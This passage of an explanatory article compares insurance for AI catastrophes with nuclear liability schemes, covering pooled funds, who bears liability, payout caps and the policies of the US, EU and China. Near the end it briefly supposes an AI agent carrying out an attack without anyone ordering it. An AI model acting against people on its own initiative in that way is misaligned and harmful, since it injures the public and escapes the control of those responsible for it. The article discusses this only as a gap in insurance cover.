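The comparison has spread beyond academic papers. Tran cites a November 2025 Financial Times article reporting that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wanted to force AI firms to buy "nuclear-style insurance". Tran expects AI to need some form of pooled compensation, but doubts that several main features of the nuclear model would work.

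American reactor owners would share the $15 billion due after a major accident among 95 reactors, but only a few companies develop the leading AI models. If five developers had to raise that sum, each would owe $3 billion. Trout regards a small industry as an advantage, because an insurer with a few large customers can examine each one closely. But a loss is harder to share among a few companies, and they could all be short of money at once. A power company would still be selling electricity after another company's reactor failed, but Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could make technology shares collapse, which would also reduce the value of insurers' investments.

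**Visibility of the accident.** A reactor accident happens at a known place, and instruments can detect the radiation. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", especially when harm builds up over years, as with biased decisions or the spread of false information. Trout concedes that insurance handles such harm badly and would limit the compulsory cover to named catastrophes. Even then, AI's part in a catastrophe could be hard to establish. Investigators of an epidemic, for example, might never learn that its creator had consulted an AI model.

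Nuclear law also had to deal with harm that appears slowly, and many members of the Paris Convention now allow injury claims for 30 years. A longer deadline helps victims whose illness appears late, but it would not help those who cannot show that AI was involved.

**Liability that the law can assign to one party.** Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the more obvious defendant, but it may be too small to pay, and the American developer may never have heard of it. Tran considers finding the right party in such a supply chain close to "practically infeasible".

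Trout argues that the law can make the developer liable without deciding who was at fault. During the drafting of the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that a similar rule could demand more than an operator could bear and let careless suppliers escape responsibility. Trout and colleagues note that the developer could usually still recover money from others, though there might be little to recover from a small company.

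American nuclear law avoids part of this dispute by requiring the operator's policy to cover anyone who might be liable. An AI law could require the same of a developer's policy, so that victims could collect without a long argument over blame. This would be harder for a model that anyone can download and alter, because its developer would be paying to insure strangers whose use of the model it cannot control.

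Capping an insurer's payments does not limit what victims lose. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. If an AI-assisted epidemic did that much harm and the law capped liability at $200 billion, victims would receive at most two cents per dollar lost. Property owners would have received about eight cents per dollar after the worst reactor accident in the 1957 study.

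The comparison does not hold for the largest disasters. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for that either. The proposed fee could not compensate anyone in that case, but it would still be useful as a tax on dangerous training that makes developers more careful.

Tran also objects to a state guarantee on political grounds. Governments supported vaccine makers and nuclear power partly because the public needed vaccines and energy, while private companies develop AI mainly for profit. With a guarantee, those companies could keep the gains while taxpayers covered the losses. Collecting contributions beforehand, as Trout recommends, would answer this objection only if the contributions were high enough to cover the risk, and nobody knows how high that is.

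### What governments have done

By early August 2026 the American government had taken no position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract, according to CSIS. In June two members of the House released a draft law, the Great American AI Act, that would make large developers hire licensed auditors. Connecticut will license up to five auditors in a trial starting in July 2027. Auditors' reports might help insurers set prices, but neither measure would provide money for losses.

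Existing terrorism insurance schemes could pay for some AI-assisted attacks. The American scheme covers a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism, and Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. An attack that an AI agent carried out without anyone ordering it would probably not qualify under either scheme.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set special liability rules for AI, in July 2025, although the EU has extended its product liability law to software.

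China has gone furthest in supporting AI insurance. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for priority technologies, including AI, with trials in three regions. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, already covers claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright or damaged someone's reputation. The guidelines are meant to speed up the adoption of new technology. CSIS mentions no promise by the Chinese government to pay for an AI catastrophe.
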